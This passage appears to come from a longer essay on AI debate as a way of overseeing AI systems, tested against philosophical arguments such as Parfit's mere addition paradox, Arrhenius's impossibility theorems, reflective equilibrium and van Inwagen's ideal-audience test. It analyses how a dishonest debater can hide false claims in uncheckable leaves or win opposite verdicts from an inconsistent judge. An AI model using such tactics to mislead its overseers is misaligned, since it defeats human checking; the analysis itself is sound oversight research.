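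The argument with 125 leaves shows why. Suppose one judge would accept every leaf and another would accept all but one. The main claim is true by the first judge's standards and false by the second's, but a checker can tell the judges apart only by asking about the leaf they disagree on. That could be any leaf, including the one the checker is least likely to ask about. The proof for other aggregators is similar, with a sensitive block in place of the single leaf.

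This reasoning treats human judgement as a black box, so knowing the verdict on one question doesn't help predict the verdict on another. A protocol could beat the bound only by using knowledge of how the verdicts are related. Shamir's proof that IP = PSPACE does this, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that its method could work for people, because one would have to "read the code" of human judgement.

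Chen and colleagues show that one question to an oracle can be enough to check all the answers a computation took from it, if the oracle's answers all lie on a polynomial of low degree. Alice has to commit to a polynomial that contains every answer she used. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false polynomial will almost certainly give the wrong value at a random point. The check assumes that Alice does not have enough computing power to break the cryptography that holds her to her commitment.

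This method would work for a database, because a computer can extend its entries to a polynomial and calculate the values between them. The random point would usually fall between entries, and nobody could ask a person for a verdict there.

If people's intuitions followed a known moral principle, that would also partly open the black box, because a verdict about one case would be evidence about others. But philosophers consult intuitions about cases largely because they disagree about the principle.

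### What uncheckable leaves do to an argument

The protocol assumes that the judge can decide every leaf. The definition of a sensitive block nevertheless suggests a test for arguments in which some leaves are uncheckable. This test is an inference from the definition and not a result that Li and colleagues state. Give the checkable leaves their correct answers and the uncheckable ones any answers at all. *The conclusion is settled despite the uncheckable leaves exactly when no set of them is a sensitive block.*

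If some set of uncheckable leaves is a sensitive block, two ways of answering those leaves lead to opposite conclusions, and nothing the judge can check favours either. If no such set exists, all ways of answering the uncheckable leaves lead to the same conclusion, so the judge can ignore them. This holds whichever provisional answers one starts with.

Suppose the judge cannot tell whether some of the 66 supporting papers are correct, perhaps because their authors never released the data. If there are 16 such papers, the other 50 are still a majority of the 99, so the assumption holds. If there are 17, only 49 remain, which is one short of a majority, so the judge cannot tell whether the assumption holds.

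Even below this threshold, uncheckable papers make lies harder to catch. If ten papers are uncheckable, a dishonest Alice who needs 17 false marks can put ten of the marks on those papers. Bob then draws from the other 56 papers, only seven of which have false marks, so his chance of hitting one falls from 25.8 percent to 12.5 percent. With 16 uncheckable papers, his chance is 2 percent. In effect, each uncheckable paper moves Alice up the table of sensitivities, towards the row with 50 papers.

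In the argument with three levels and 970,299 leaves, 4,913 uncheckable leaves (17 × 17 × 17) can leave the conclusion open if they are in the worst possible places, but fewer cannot. In the argument with 125 leaves, one uncheckable leaf is enough to leave the conclusion open.

The test depends on the judge knowing which leaves are uncheckable. A judge with a confident but biased opinion about a leaf would count it as checkable and judge it wrongly, and the test would not reveal the error.

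### Deductive arguments and cumulative cases

A deductive argument usually needs all of its premises. The argument about promises to the dead, for example, needs three, one of which is that the dead have interests. If the judge cannot decide that premise, it is a sensitive block by itself. Even if the other two were certain, the judge could establish only that the conclusion holds if the dead have interests.

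The argument is also so short that sensitivity hardly affects how much checking it needs. With three premises, Bob has at most three things to check, and any reasonable limit on ρ would admit the argument. In a long proof, by contrast, each step may be easy to check, but there are too many of them. Barnes's objection that the stability condition excludes proofs therefore has less force for a typical argument in ethics, which fails because there is no way to check its premises.

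Deductive arguments fit the model badly in another way. The aggregator has to give the right answer whenever it receives correct answers to the subclaims, even if some subclaims are false. But a false premise in a philosophical argument does not make the conclusion false, because there may be other reasons to believe it. If Bob refutes a premise, the judge learns that Alice's argument fails, but not that breaking the promise is harmless.

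Alice can sometimes work around a premise that nobody can check. Suppose she argues that if the dead have interests, breaking the promise is wrong because it harms them, and if they have none, it is still wrong because it undermines a practice that living people rely on. Reversing the claim that the dead have interests leaves her conclusion unchanged, so by the test, the judge no longer has to decide whether that claim is true. But the judge still has to accept both conditionals, and each contains a moral claim.

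A cumulative case relies on many considerations, each of which supports the conclusion to some degree. For promises to the dead, these might include our judgements about wills, secrets told in confidence and slandering someone who has died. Suppose there are nine considerations and the participants agree to accept the conclusion if at least five support it. If eight do, the participants can still accept the conclusion even when the judge cannot decide three of those eight.

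This advantage disappears if one consideration dominates. Suppose all nine favour the conclusion, which needs more than half the total weight, but one counts as much as the other eight together. Doubt about that one is then enough to leave the question open. The same happens if all nine rest on a single intuition, since reversing it would reverse them all. Counting considerations is therefore not enough to show that a case is stable.

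The weights are a further problem because Li and colleagues assume that all parties agree on the aggregator at the start and that people can easily check that a proposed breakdown fits it. Researchers could agree to follow the majority of published papers before anyone looks at them, though that rule is crude. Philosophers have no agreed way to weigh a judgement about wills against a general principle about harm. If Alice and Bob disagree about the weights, the judge must decide that too, and the whole case may depend on it.

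Alice can also combine the two kinds of argument. She could offer three necessary premises and support each one with a majority vote over 99 pieces of evidence, 66 of them favourable. The sensitivities multiply to about 12, so the debate still takes little computation, and under each premise the judge could leave up to 16 of the favourable pieces undecided. This approach is promising for factual premises, but it is much less clear whether a moral premise could ever have dozens of separate pieces of evidence.

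Li and colleagues consider it natural to reject sensitive arguments, those that depend heavily on individual pieces of evidence, when the judge's verdicts are fuzzy. They advise being very suspicious of any such argument that needs a fuzzy human judgement at every step. By this standard, a valid argument from five contested intuitions is suspect even if each intuition seems plausible.

The drawback is that some questions receive no answer. If the limit on ρ is 4, Alice loses with an argument from five necessary premises even when all five are true and easy to check. If neither "yes" nor "no" has a sufficiently stable argument, she loses whichever she says, and her loss is no evidence that she was wrong. A dishonest Alice cannot exploit this, so the result is safe, but it does not help someone who has to decide whether to keep the promise. A higher limit would admit more arguments but require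 more checks. At a limit of 20, finding a lie across three levels could take 8,000 checks on average. Raising the limit would not help if the judge cannot check a necessary premise.

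## A debate in population ethics whose premises cannot all be true

A debate about a moral argument can go wrong even when the argument is so short that a judge can read every premise in a minute. A clear example comes from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) described several judgements about such outcomes that most people are inclined to accept but that cannot all be true. He called this the mere addition paradox.

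### From A to Z

Suppose a number measures how well a person's life goes, and any number above 0 means the life is worth living. Population A contains 1,000 people at level 100. Population A+ contains the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 at level 20, who live so far away that neither group knows of the other. In population B, all 2,000 people are at level 70.

A+ does not seem worse than A, because the first group has lost nothing and the extra people have lives worth living. B seems better than A+, because moving from A+ to B would lower each person in the better-off group by 30 points and raise each person in the worse-off group by 50. If B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, then B cannot be worse than A. But many people who compare A and B directly think that B is worse, because everyone in B is worse off than everyone in A.

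The same two steps can start again from B, and each repetition doubles the population and lowers the level by 30 percent:

| Population | People and levels | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 1,000 at 100, 1,000 at 20 | 120,000 | 60 |
| B | 2,000 at 70 | 140,000 | 70 |
| B+ | 2,000 at 70, 2,000 at 14 | 168,000 | 42 |
| C | 4,000 at 49 | 196,000 | 49 |
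| Z, after 13 doublings | 8,192,000 at 0.97 | about 7.9 million | 0.97 |

In Z, millions of people have lives barely worth living. Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion" is the claim that some such population would be better than one whose members have excellent lives. His own groups contain ten billion people each. The size matters because many people think extra lives add more value when a population is small, but the argument works the same way.

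Reaching Z takes one more assumption. Parfit points out that "not worse than" does not carry over from one comparison to the next. A prize jury might think that each of two poets is neither better nor worse than a certain novelist, and still rank the second poet above the first. Similarly, C might not be worse than B, and B might not be worse than A, although C is worse than A. To rule this out, the argument needs the premise that of any two populations, either one is better or they are exactly equally good.

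### One judge, two opposite verdicts

The paradox can now be put as four claims, at least one of which must be false:

- *Addition*: Extra people whose lives are worth living, and who affect nobody else, do not make an outcome worse.
- *Levelling*: An outcome improves if a worse-off group rises, and an equally large better-off group falls, to a common level, and the first group gains more than the second loses.
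- *Ranking*: Of any two populations, one is better or they are equally good. This order is transitive, so if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as W, then X is at least as good as W.
- *Quality*: Z is worse than A.

Suppose a judge who has never heard of the paradox would accept each claim on its own. Alice argues that Z is not worse than A and offers Addition, Levelling and Ranking as subclaims. Together they imply her answer, so Bob has to dispute one of them, and he loses whichever he picks. If he disputes Addition, the judge considers 1,000 people who have lost nothing and 1,000 others with lives worth living, and decides for Alice. If he disputes Levelling, the judge sees that the worse-off gain more than the better-off lose. Ranking seems to follow from what "better" means.

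In another debate, Alice defends the answer that Z is worse than A. This is Quality, which the judge accepts. If Bob asks what is wrong with the argument for the opposite answer, she says that Addition is false, because Quality, Levelling and Ranking together imply that at least one of the thirteen additions made things worse. Bob must dispute one of those three premises, but the judge accepts them all. The judge never rules on Addition, because its denial is Alice's conclusion and not one of her leaves.

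Any three of the four claims imply that the fourth is false. Alice can therefore lead a judge who accepts all four to reject any one of them by using the other three as premises.

Given the judge's verdicts, each debate taken alone goes as the 2018 proof predicts, but the two trees give opposite answers to the same question. The theorem assumes that the judge's verdicts at the leaves are true, and these four verdicts cannot all be true on any theory of ethics. Alice won one of the debates with a false answer, the first if Z is worse than A and the second if it is not. An observer can therefore know that soundness fails without having any opinion about Z.

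Treating human judgement as the standard of correctness, as in doubly-efficient debate, does not help here, because two plans that rely on the same oracle H and make no logical mistake produce opposite answers.

This failure has a different cause from the failure of an obfuscated argument, where Bob would win if he could find the false claim. Here, picking one of the four claims at random gives him at least a one in four chance of finding a false one, but the judge would accept that claim anyway, so more computing power would not help him. The test for uncheckable leaves would not detect the problem either, because this judge feels sure of all four claims.

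A panel of judges can also accept all four claims even if each judge is consistent. Suppose 100 judges each reject one claim and accept the other three, with 25 judges rejecting each claim. If the panel votes on each leaf, every claim passes by 75 to 25.

### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

A judge might hope that the trouble comes from some peculiarity of Parfit's example. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved theorems that make this unlikely. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, showed that any ranking of populations by welfare that meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three counterintuitive consequences. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, used weaker conditions that are harder to reject. There are five:

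- *Egalitarian Dominance*: If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the second, then the first is better.
- *General Non-Extreme Priority*: There is some number of people such that giving all of them very good lives, instead of lives barely worth living, makes up for a slight loss to one other person.
- *Non-Elitism*: A slight loss to one person is acceptable if it raises enough worse-off people to the level that this person then has.
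- *Weak Non-Sadism*: There is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding those bad lives.
- *Weak Quality Addition*: Whatever population already exists, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living.

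The theorem is that no population axiology satisfies all five conditions. A population axiology ranks populations by the relation "at least as good as". The theorem assumes that this ranking is transitive, but not that every pair of populations can be ranked. Someone who thinks some outcomes can only be compared roughly could still reject a condition that requires one outcome to be "at least as good" as another.

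The proof combines small changes into large ones. Non-Elitism, for example, covers only a slight loss to one person, but Arrhenius applies it repeatedly to derive a much broader rule. Under this rule, if enough people at a low level are added to any number of people at a high level, the result is no better than the same total number of people at any given level in between. The rule serves the same purpose as Levelling in Parfit's argument.

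Some philosophers escape the theorem by denying that a finite series of slight losses can lead from a very good life to a very bad one. They must then hold that at least one loss along the way is not slight. Others might accept such a series but still think that some number of excellent days is better than any number of dull ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) describes, there must then be two neighbouring kinds of day, perhaps differing by one pinprick, such that some number of the better kind outweighs any number of the worse.

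None of the five conditions forbids the Repugnant Conclusion, so accepting it does not help satisfy them. Weak Quality Addition forbids something worse, which Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. For example, a population of 1,000 people at level −100 and 200,001 people at level 1 has a total welfare one point higher than a population of 1,000 people at level 100. Anyone who ranks populations by total welfare must therefore prefer the population with the suffering people. The same holds for any number of suffering people, if there are enough barely good lives to outweigh their suffering.

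The five conditions and transitivity are six claims that cannot all be true. A judge who found all six convincing would accept an argument from any five against the sixth. Spears and Budolfson's *Repugnant conclusions* shows that, on a broader definition of "repugnant conclusion", every candidate ranking in population economics implies one.

### Showing the judge every claim

The simplest fix is to let the judge see all four claims before ruling on any of them. Reading four sentences takes little time, and a judge who knows the claims conflict will not award Alice both debates. But the judge must then decide which claim to give up, and splitting the question into smaller ones has not made that decision easier.

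The judge cannot tell from the conflict alone which claim to reject. As Parfit notes, one could say of any of the claims, not just Addition, that it must be false because it is inconsistent with the others. He thinks that anyone who rejects Addition has to compare only A and A+ and believe that it was bad in itself that the extra people ever lived.

Developers could also keep a record of the judge's verdicts and forbid later verdicts from contradicting earlier ones. The judge would then accept the first three claims raised and have to reject the fourth, so Alice could defend either answer about Z by choosing their order. Expert judges might not be much safer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* cites a study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and framing of cases affected professional philosophers' judgements. Neither reflection nor expertise on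 the topic reduced the effect.

Perhaps the judge accepts Addition only because the question leaves out B. The philosopher David Boonin-Vail similarly proposed that choosing A+ is no worse than choosing A when these are the only options, but is worse when B is also available. Parfit (1996) replied to this proposal in *Acts and Outcomes*.

Parfit agrees that choices can work this way. Suppose that someone could save a stranger's arm by making a great personal sacrifice. Saving it would be admirable, and doing nothing would be permissible. But if the same sacrifice could save both arms, saving only one would be wrong, and so worse than doing nothing. The judge's verdicts on choices might therefore become consistent if every question listed all the options.

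But the paradox is about which outcome is better, whether or not anyone chose it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines that A+ was the actual state of the world in some past century and never changed into B. He finds it implausible that whether A would have been better depends on whether B had been possible.

### Asking for degrees of belief

Another repair replaces "true" and "false" with probabilities. Since the four claims cannot all be true, the probabilities that they are false must add up to at least 100 percent. A judge who is 90 percent confident in each claim has only 40 percentage points of doubt in total, so these figures are inconsistent. A consistent judge's confidence in the four claims can average at most 75 percent.

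This shows the judge how much confidence to give up but not where. Both of these judges are consistent:

| | Addition | Levelling | Ranking | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 90% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Second judge | 30% | 95% | 95% | 80% |

The first judge thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Z is not worse than A, while the second thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Z is worse. Each judge would now let Alice win only one of the two debates, and it would be a different debate for each judge.

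The protocol also has to use the probabilities rather than round them to true or false. A judge who is 75 percent confident in each of the four claims is consistent, but if the rules count any claim above 50 percent as true, this judge accepts all four and Alice again wins both debates. People who give a probability for one claim at a time also have no reason to make their figures consistent. Someone has to show them the whole set and ask them to revise their figures, and they must again choose what to give up.

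### Reflective equilibrium and its end points

Philosophers have a method for making this choice, called reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described it for logic in 1955, though he didn't use that name. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he held that we justify an inference by showing that it follows valid rules, and justify the rules by showing that they agree with our judgements about particular inferences.

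John Rawls applied the method to ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in his version start from considered judgements, which they make when they are calm and well informed and have nothing to gain. They look for principles that fit these judgements, then revise the principles or the judgements until the two agree. In a narrow equilibrium, they make only small corrections to their judgements. In a wide equilibrium, they consider every plausible principle and the arguments for and against it, and may change their minds completely. Rawls doubted that anyone could fully reach this ideal.

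Developers could therefore ask the judge to go through this process before any debate. A judge in equilibrium would have given up at least one of the four claims, so the remaining verdicts would be consistent and Alice could no longer win both debates. The theorem would then apply, with the judge's settled view as the standard of correctness. But a coherent view can still be false, and the outcome would depend on which view the judge reached.

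Rawls acknowledged that even one person's reflection may not have a unique end point, and that the principles they settle on may depend on their starting judgements and the course of their reflection. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, studied this with a computer model. A simulated thinker starts with a set of accepted sentences, then alternately adjusts a theory and the set to make the two fit, keep the theory simple and wide in scope, and stay close to the starting point. The model draws on seven sentences linked by randomly generated arguments. When two adjustments are equally good, the thinker chooses at random, and Freivogel followed every path that could result.

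Of 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those led to only one. Freivogel compared 2,444 pairs of thinkers who started from different places and each had a single end point. The two end points matched in only 648 pairs, about 27 percent.

Reflection reduced disagreement. The share of pairs of positions that were compatible rose from 7 percent at the start to 31 percent at the end. A second set of simulations covered every possible starting position for 30 argument structures, and a median of 870 starting positions per structure ended in 22 equilibria. But in every structure, each sentence appeared in at least one equilibrium and its negation appeared in at least one.

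The simulated thinkers had no moral beliefs and could not discuss their results with each other as philosophers do, so the simulation does not predict how often two people would agree about Z. It does show that a process can remove most inconsistencies and still lead to opposite answers. Defenders of the method accept this possibility. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests that people who reach different equilibria should look for the point where they diverged and ask who made the better decision there. If neither did, both views may be equally justified. In a debate about Z, two equally justified judges would then give different answers to the same perfectly played game.

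### Which claim to give up

For each of the four claims, some philosophers have defended a view that rejects it. People can reject Addition by ranking populations by average welfare, which puts A first, B second and A+ last. This view avoids ranking Z above A, but Parfit objects to it with a case called Hell Three. Most people there have lives much worse than nothing, and tyrants promise that any children they have will suffer slightly less than they do. The average view implies that these people ought to have children, because that would raise the average.

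A critical-level view rejects Addition in another way. It sets a level above 0, say 25, and counts each life by how far it is above or below that level. The extra people in A+ then count as −5 each, so A+ is worse than A, and nearly all of Z counts against it. But adding one person at −20 counts as −45, while adding ten people at 20 counts as −50, so the view implies that it would be better to create one miserable person than ten people whose lives are worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Sadistic Conclusion.

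Someone who rejects Levelling must think that the 30 points each better-off person loses matter more than the 50 points each worse-off person gains. Parfit calls this the Elitist View and thinks few people would accept it in the actual world.

A more modest option is to keep transitivity and give up only Ranking's claim that all populations are exactly comparable. B might then be not worse than A, as with the two poets, even though Z is worse than A. Parfit therefore constructed a second version of the paradox in which nearly every step is an improvement. It begins with twenty billion people who have extremely good lives. In the next population, twenty billion people are even better off, and many others have lives just good enough that nobody can honestly wish they had never existed. Each later change makes better-off people slightly worse off and benefits an equal number of worse-off people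 much more. The sequence ends with an enormous population of deprived people that is better than the original one. Parfit wrote in 1996 that his longer treatment in the book was flawed because he had claimed that whether inequality is bad can depend on how it came about.

*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) gives a shorter argument that also avoids rough comparisons. World A has one million people at welfare level 100. In his A+, these people are at level 101, and another 99 million people exist at level 1. In his Z, all 100 million people are at level 3. A+ is better than A because everyone in A gains, and Z is better than A+ because it has more total welfare, equally distributed. By transitivity, Z is better than A.

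Huemer accepts this conclusion, and Arrhenius lists Mackie, Hare, Tännsjö and Ryberg as others who have argued for accepting it. Huemer gives several signs that an intuition needs revision, such as conflict with firmer intuitions, a plausible explanation of how it could be mistaken, and several independent arguments against it. He thinks the intuition about Z has all of them. People may imagine living in each world and choose the one they would enjoy more, which ignores how many others get to live. They are also bad at imagining large numbers, so a billion lives feel much like a million.

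A judge who followed Huemer would accept Addition, Levelling and Ranking and reject Quality, so only the first of Alice's two debates would succeed. Whether this corrects a bias or discards a sound judgement is disputed. Huemer supports the step to A+ by asking what everyone in either world would prefer out of self-interest. This test also relies on imagining oneself in a world, though in every position rather than just one. His argument leads him to rank populations by total welfare, which also implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

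The other half of Ranking is transitivity. *Rethinking the Good* (Temkin, 2014) contrasts two accounts of what makes an outcome good. On the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's goodness depends only on its own features, while on the Essentially Comparative View it can also depend on what the outcome is compared with. If the Essentially Comparative View is right, the considerations that matter when comparing neighbouring populations may differ from those that matter when comparing A with Z. A+ could then be better than A, and Z better than A+, even though Z is worse than A.

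Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, describes Temkin as arguing that such cases give us reason to doubt transitivity. But the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Temkin's 2012 book *Rethinking the Good* notes that he does not say we should reject it, only that we must give up something that now seems obvious and that transitivity is one candidate. Huemer names Rachels, Andreou and Quinn among those who have denied transitivity.

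A judge who rejects transitivity can keep all the verdicts about particular populations. The usual objection is the money pump, in which someone who starts with A and prefers A+ to A, Z to A+, and A to Z would pay a dollar for each exchange and end up with A again, three dollars poorer. Some philosophers reply that it may not always be rational to choose the better of two options.

Alice and Bob settle how Z compares with A by splitting the question into 26 comparisons between neighbouring populations, two for each doubling. If "better" is not transitive, correct answers to all 26 do not settle the question, and the judge would have to compare A and Z directly.

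Finally, the judge could report only a conditional result. After the first debate, the judge would report that if Addition, Levelling and Ranking are true, Quality is false. After the second, the judge would report that if Quality, Levelling and Ranking are true, Addition is false. These results are logically equivalent, since both mean that the four claims are not all true. The debates no longer contradict each other, and a judge can confirm the result without deciding which claims to believe. But a government choosing between policies that would lead to A or to B would still not know which outcome is better.

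## Van Inwagen's test: can a philosophical argument win over neutral judges?

A better judge might not be enough to settle philosophical debates. Several of the failures described so far come from the judge, who may be biased, inattentive or committed to inconsistent claims. But the philosopher Peter van Inwagen has imagined an audience better than any real one, and he thinks no known argument for a substantive philosophical claim would win it over.

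Van Inwagen developed the test to assess the argument from evil. The argument says that an all-powerful and morally perfect God would not allow evil to exist, that evil exists, and that there is therefore no God. In *The Problem of Evil*, Van Inwagen (2005) stages a debate between two characters, Atheist and Theist, before an audience of agnostics with no opinion on whether God exists. Atheist tries to convert the agnostics, while Theist at first tries only to show that the argument should not convert them. Neither cares whether the other accepts a premise, since only the audience's reaction counts.

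His 2006 book of the same title turns this into a general test. An argument for a claim succeeds if an ideal proponent could use it to convert an audience of ideal agnostics while an ideal opponent uses every rational means to prevent it. Fischer and Tognazzini (2007) recount in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure* that he had considered two stricter tests. One required an argument to compel anyone who understood it, and the other required it to convert a determined opponent. He rejected both because he doubted that any argument for a substantive philosophical claim could pass.

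### An ideal debate beside an AI debate

The two kinds of debate share the same roles but fill them differently:

| | AI debate, in the 2018 theorem | Van Inwagen's ideal debate |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Unlimited computing power, and each plays to win | The highest possible intelligence, and each weighs arguments honestly |
| Judge | Limited to polynomial time, but never wrong about a leaf | As intelligent as the debaters and neutral on the question |
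| Length | A polynomial number of statements | As long as anyone finds necessary |
| What the judge decides | One claim at the end of one branch | Whether to believe the conclusion after hearing everything |
| Possible results | Alice wins or Bob wins | The audience converts or stays agnostic |

The audience is not neutral about everything. Hu explains in *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* that van Inwagen draws the audience from our own time and culture, so it holds the beliefs that most people take for granted. Some of those beliefs may be false, so a successful argument can have a false conclusion. Van Inwagen's example is an argument that space is infinite, which might have convinced an eighteenth-century audience but would fail today because many scientists think space may be finite.

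If this audience could not decide a moral premise after unlimited discussion, a hurried judge who reaches the same premise at the end of a debate branch is unlikely to decide it reliably.

The last row of the table matters just as much because Theist wins if the audience stays in doubt, and raising doubt is easier than proving the opposite. Van Inwagen compares it to defending a friend, Clarissa, who left two small children alone at night. You might tell your disapproving aunt that perhaps one of them fell ill and Clarissa, who has no phone, went out for help. You don't claim to know this, but if it is a real possibility, your aunt's conclusion is premature.

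If an AI debate used the same rule, Alice would lose whenever the judge remained unsure. The rule would protect people from false conclusions, but if van Inwagen is right, Alice would lose whichever side of a philosophical question she took. Alexander complains that on van Inwagen's account, anyone who starts out agnostic about a philosophical claim should stay agnostic forever.

A judge who has to name a winner avoids this problem, but the verdict then depends on how much evidence the judge requires. Hanna (2014), in *Philosophical success*, points out that van Inwagen never settles this. Van Inwagen compares the audience to a criminal jury, which needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, but elsewhere he asks only whether a claim is "probably false". Suppose an argument raises the ideal agnostics' confidence in its conclusion from 50 to 60 percent. It fails by the jury's standard but succeeds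 if the conclusion only has to be more likely true than not.

Fischer and Tognazzini would measure an argument's success by degree, according to how far it moves a neutral agnostic. They also find it odd that van Inwagen rejects stricter tests because no argument would pass them, when he believes that no argument passes his own.

In an AI debate with a forced verdict, 60 percent is enough for Alice to win. So philosophical debates could have winners even if van Inwagen is right about his test. But a trained system can answer without running the debate, and unless it also reports the 60 percent, the user could easily mistake a slight advantage for a settled answer.

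### From lasting disagreement to failure

Nobody can assemble the ideal audience. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reviewer of *Being, Freedom, and Method*, a volume of essays on van Inwagen's work, thinks that only God has a real chance of knowing what that audience would conclude. Van Inwagen relies instead on the record of actual philosophers, who have long examined the well-known arguments under conditions he considers close enough to ideal. If one of those arguments could convert ideal agnostics, he reasons, its conclusion would very probably have more support among philosophers than any substantive thesis has. He infers that all the well-known arguments fail.

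Surveys confirm that philosophers disagree widely about free will. According to Hanna, about 59 percent of the professional philosophers in the 2009 PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier events determine everything they do. Another 13.7 percent favoured libertarianism, the view that people have free will and determinism is false, and about 12 percent thought that nobody has free will. The survey's organisers, David Bourget and David Chalmers, repeated it in 2020 with a broader group and again found about 59 percent for compatibilism, with 19 percent for libertarianism and 11 percent for the denial of free will. The two groups are not strictly comparable, but the figures show no movement towards agreement.

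Chalmers has also asked why philosophers converge so much less than scientists do. Part of his answer is that an opponent can usually deny some premise of a philosophical argument without giving up much. In an AI debate, Bob would direct the debate to that premise.

How strongly lasting disagreement counts against an argument depends on how often a successful argument would produce agreement. Suppose someone starts out thinking it 50 percent likely that a well-known argument passes van Inwagen's test, and that an argument that fails the test never produces wide agreement. If a successful argument would produce agreement 90 percent of the time, continued disagreement lowers that probability to about 9 percent. If a successful argument would produce agreement 30 percent of the time, the probability falls only to about 41 percent.

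There are reasons to think that rate is low. Ballantyne (2013), in *Knockdown Arguments*, observes that philosophical arguments are easy to misunderstand, because of vague language and the limits of the people involved, and that far fewer people have worked on philosophy than on science. He concludes that we should suspend judgement about whether good arguments would have brought agreement. Another reason is that van Inwagen's test disregards whether an argument converts committed opponents, yet most of the philosophers whose disagreement he cites have already taken sides. A better experiment would follow people who begin with no view and record what views they reach.

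Kelly and McGrath (2017), in *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?*, likewise deny that disagreement among actual philosophers gives good reason to think that every argument fails the test. That disagreement also concerns only arguments people have already found. AI debaters might find better ones, so the failure of known arguments does not settle what optimal play could achieve.

Van Inwagen's conclusion that "all philosophical arguments for substantive theses fail" may also apply to any argument for it. Hanna notes that if the conclusion is itself a substantive thesis and is true, then no philosophical argument for it can succeed.

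In a passage quoted in Daly's *Persistent Philosophical Disagreement*, van Inwagen holds that metaphysics has no established facts except facts about what people think or once thought. If he is right, a debate whose final claims are settled by human judgement could correctly report what people think about free will without establishing whether it exists.

### When the audience itself is divided

Van Inwagen assumes that the ideal agnostics would all respond the same way. Hanna sees no reason to expect this, because removing bias and incompetence does not obviously remove differences in intuition. An argument might therefore convince some of the audience and leave the rest unmoved. Hanna proposes instead that an argument succeeds if enough of the audience would find that it meets the appropriate standard of evidence. He leaves "enough" open but rejects unanimity and very large majorities as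 too demanding.

In 1985 the philosopher Robert Fogelin described an extreme version of such a split, which he called deep disagreement. In an ordinary dispute, the parties share many background beliefs and ways of settling differences, and arguments work by drawing on these. Two people who disagree about the length of a table, for example, can measure it. In a deep disagreement, the parties dispute the background itself. One of Fogelin's examples was abortion, where two people may agree on every biological fact about a fetus and still disagree about what gives a being moral standing. He thought argument could not resolve such disputes.

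As with the atheist and the Christian, this matters for AI debate mainly when potential judges are divided, because the choice of judge then decides the question. Under Hanna's rule, a panel would need to know before the debate what counts as "enough", and the losing side of a deep disagreement would have little reason to treat a majority as evidence.

### Arguments that did settle something

Kelly and McGrath also reject the test itself. In Hu's account of their objection, any reasonable test should count a short argument as a success if it is plainly valid, has premises that everybody knows, and reaches an important philosophical conclusion. But ideal agnostics would know the premises and, being perfect logicians, would already believe the conclusion. The argument would therefore convert nobody and fail van Inwagen's test.

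Hu replies that a person can know two things without putting them together. Someone may know that flowers are the reproductive organs of plants, and that people lay flowers on graves, without having concluded that people lay reproductive organs on graves. Ideal agnostics could be perfect at logic but only ordinary at thinking of which facts to combine, so an argument could convert them by combining the facts for them.

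This problem does not arise for AI debate, because the judge has limited time and has not worked out everything that follows from what they know. Debate is most promising for long arguments from known premises. Whether to doubt van Inwagen's thesis therefore depends on whether philosophy contains any such arguments.

Van Inwagen and the philosopher David Lewis denied that philosophy contains "knockdown" arguments. Ballantyne takes these to be arguments so strong that someone who understands one, and has no reason to doubt that they do, would be seriously irrational to reject its conclusion. Lewis allowed that Gödel and Gettier might be exceptions, and their arguments are useful to compare because they end in different kinds of claim.

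Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms of the usual kind can settle every question of arithmetic. This ended a hope that mattered to philosophy as well as mathematics. A computer can check every leaf of the argument, because each one is a step in a proof.

In 1963, Edmund Gettier attacked the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the person who gets the job will have ten coins in their pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins too. His belief is true and justified, but most readers judge that he did not know it, because he was right by luck.

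Suppose Alice defends the old definition and Bob presents this case. The story makes Smith's belief true, but calling it justified requires the further assumption that good but misleading evidence can justify a belief. The debate will probably end on the claim that Smith does not know, which no proof or observation establishes. That claim is an intuition about a case, like the claim that breaking a promise to a dead person wrongs that person. Gettier's intuition is distinctive because so many philosophers share it.

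The form of the dispute also helped. A definition must hold in every possible case, so Bob needs only one counterexample, while someone who proposes a new definition must defend it against cases nobody has yet imagined. Van Inwagen therefore treats "knowledge is not justified true belief" as a minor thesis and "knowledge is justified true belief" as a substantive one. Ballantyne doubts this distinction, since refuting a definition that philosophers had supposedly accepted since Plato seems substantive.

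Ballantyne also offers positive examples. Astronomers have established that the earth rotates, which entails that there is motion, contrary to the ancient philosopher Zeno. The pianist Oscar Peterson was born in 1925, which entails that the world did not come into existence five minutes ago. Ballantyne argues that if the factual premises are beyond reasonable doubt, so are these philosophical conclusions.

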